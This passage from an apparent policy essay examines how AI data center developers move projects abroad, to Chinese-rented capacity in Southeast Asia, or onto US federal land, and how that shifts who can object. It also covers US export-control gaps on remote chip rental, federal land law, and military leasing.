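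Governments could also keep backup copies in other countries. Estonia has stored its core databases in Luxembourg since 2019, in a data center that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval. A Gulf state that wanted the same arrangement would have to persuade its host to accept servers the host couldn't inspect. If the host were a democracy, the backup could raise the same questions about secrecy as a data center under an NDA.

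### Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia

American export rules restrict sales of the best Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, but the law treats renting computing time on those chips differently. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate exports, reexports and transfers of goods within a foreign country, all of which involve a chip crossing a border or changing hands. Neither happens when a company rents computing time over the internet.

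Anthropic isn't on the list of approved companies, so it would need permission to have advanced chips shipped to its own data center in the UAE. It could probably rent the same chips there from Amazon without permission, because Amazon would be the company that received them. Export regulations define an end user as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and a remote customer uses the chips without receiving them.

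US export law applies to Chinese companies abroad if they buy the hardware. According to Mondaq, guidance of May 31, 2026 confirms that an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore can't avoid the rule by taking delivery in Malaysia. But if an independent Malaysian company buys the chips, BIS currently does not enforce the worldwide license requirement for Malaysia, and the company can then have a Chinese customer.

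Some remote use is still restricted. BIS warned in May 2025 that suppliers may need a license if they know that a cloud company will use the chips to train models for a Chinese party and that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. US citizens and companies also face limits on helping with such work. The rules do not cover ordinary commercial training for a Chinese company.

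Congress has considered closing the gap. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control, so that BIS could require a license for some foreign customers of cloud services. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but did not pass the Senate, and the current one will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027. The act would only give BIS the power to write rules, and BIS would still have to decide which customers, chips and amounts of computing to cover.

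The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed one restriction on direct sales to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. The change did not cover Nvidia's most advanced chips of the time, so Chinese companies still had a reason to rent those abroad.

Some of these rentals are well documented. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which the telecommunications company Indosat had bought. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers owned by non-Chinese companies. Neither report showed that the rentals themselves broke US law.

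Allegations that a company has smuggled chips or hidden who owns them are a separate matter. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had helped China get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe that its products had been diverted. The existence of an investigation doesn't establish that Megaspeed broke the rules, and outsiders would have difficulty telling a Singaporean cloud company with a lawful Chinese customer from one with an unlawful Chinese owner behind it.

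A Chinese tenant in Malaysia can be as hard for residents to identify as an American tenant in Ohio. The Malaysian state of Johor said in late 2025 that it had stopped approving the data centers that use the most water, a concern unrelated to export law. A host government can therefore face pressure from residents over water and from the US government over the tenant at the same time.

In response to American pressure, Malaysia has required permits to export or transship US-made AI chips since July 2025. The permits cover chips leaving the country, but not Chinese companies' use of chips in Malaysia. If Washington restricted remote use, landlords and utilities that had built for Chinese customers could lose those customers without having broken any local rule, and residents would have to pay for unused power lines.

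### Land owned by the US government

An American developer can also avoid county jurisdiction without going abroad by building on federal land. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to make suitable federal land available for data centers. The Energy Department chose sites at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases.

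Many government sites already have roads, security and large power lines. The Energy Department's sites have also long hosted hazardous industry, so a data center may seem mild by comparison. However, people near a contaminated site may have good reason to distrust official assurances about a new data center.

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause generally prevents a county from using zoning to block what the federal government does on federal land. A private tenant there has less protection. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest. The court distinguished environmental regulation from deciding how federal land may be used, which it assumed federal law barred the state from doing. How far state and local rules apply also depends on how the government acquired the land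 and how much authority the state gave up.

| Approval | On private land | On leased federal land |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | The city or county can often refuse | Usually cannot block a use that the federal agency has approved |
| Air permit | The state or local air agency | Still needed |
| Grid connection | The utility, sometimes with the state regulator | Still needed if the site uses the grid |
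| Water from a local system | The water utility | Still needed if the site uses that system |
| Environmental review | Depends mainly on state law | Federal review of the lease, unless an exemption applies |
| Local taxes | The owner pays, unless the county grants relief | The land is exempt, but the tenant's interest may be taxable |

A county that can't refuse the land use also loses much of its power to demand quieter cooling or a contribution to local services. Residents can still object during the federal environmental review or sue, but they have to persuade a national agency or a federal judge instead of local officials they can vote out.

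Federal environmental review has also weakened. The July 2025 order told agencies to use exemptions from detailed environmental study where they could. Two months earlier, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what such a study must cover. A lawsuit may still delay a lease, but it is now less likely to stop one by showing that the agency overlooked an indirect effect.

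The PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, which is partly on Energy Department land, already has OpenAI as a tenant. The campus still lacked permits when OpenAI announced the deal, so it is evidence that federal land can attract a tenant, but not yet that data centers get built faster there. Ordinary local rules still apply to the part of the campus outside the federal boundary. OpenAI named itself as the user before construction, so federal ownership did not keep its identity hidden.

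### How military demand enters the case

Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the military lease out land only if the lease is advantageous to the United States and its terms promote national defense or the public interest. The tenant must pay at least fair market value but can pay in kind, for example with utility services for the base. The tenant doesn't have to do military work, so a commercial data center could meet these conditions by improving a base's power supply while serving ordinary chatbot users.

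The armed forces are also customers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Supporters can therefore present a data center as part of national defense even if military users need only a small part of its capacity. A county might accept noise from a site that mainly serves the military but not from one used mainly to generate advertising copy. Companies and the military have little reason to publish how much of a site's capacity goes to military use.

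The Justice Department has also made this argument about private land, in defending xAI's turbines in Southaven. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt federal agencies' own emission sources when doing so is in the "paramount interest of the United States", but that exemption may not cover a private tenant's turbines, even on military land.

Military ties can protect a site or endanger it. An American base already has guards and controlled entrances, which a commercial developer would otherwise have to pay for. In Abu Dhabi, the nearby air base was a target during the war. The two cases differ mostly in their distance from the enemy, but a data center that serves the military may be a more attractive target anywhere, including for sabotage or espionage.

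### Where the objections go

| Arrangement | Who loses influence | Who gains influence | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chips and developers in the UAE | American counties; Emirati residents never had much | US export officials, Congress, the Emirati government | Chip access ends, or an enemy attacks |
| Chinese companies renting in Southeast Asia | US export officials, under current law | Landlords and host governments | A new US rule cuts off the customer |
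| US federal land | The local zoning body | The agency that owns the land, and federal judges | A new administration, a lawsuit or a missing state permit |

Building a data center in the UAE avoids a dispute in an American county. But the chips need an approval that expires in April 2027, and the war has forced officials to rethink most of the campus. A data center rented in Southeast Asia still has local effects, and it adds a dispute between governments about who its customers are. Building on federal land keeps the data center near American residents, so this arrangement is the most likely to turn a zoning dispute into one over whether the federal government should be able to override a town.

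These larger disputes may be rarer than fights at planning commissions, but each can affect more capacity. A county's refusal usually stops one project, while one export decision could affect every chip that G42 has yet to receive. A law on remote access could affect Chinese tenants in several countries. A company with sites in many American counties faces more hearings but cannot lose 5 GW at any one of them.

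There is very little evidence about what people in host countries think. The German experiment on data center operators doesn't show what Emiratis or Malaysians think. Polling in the UAE would be hard to interpret, since people may not feel free to criticize a project that the president's brother leads. In Malaysia and Indonesia, where elections are competitive, researchers could ask whether residents care more about a data center's water use or its tenant's nationality. Until they do, a lack of protest abroad is better evidence of whether people can object than of whether they want to.
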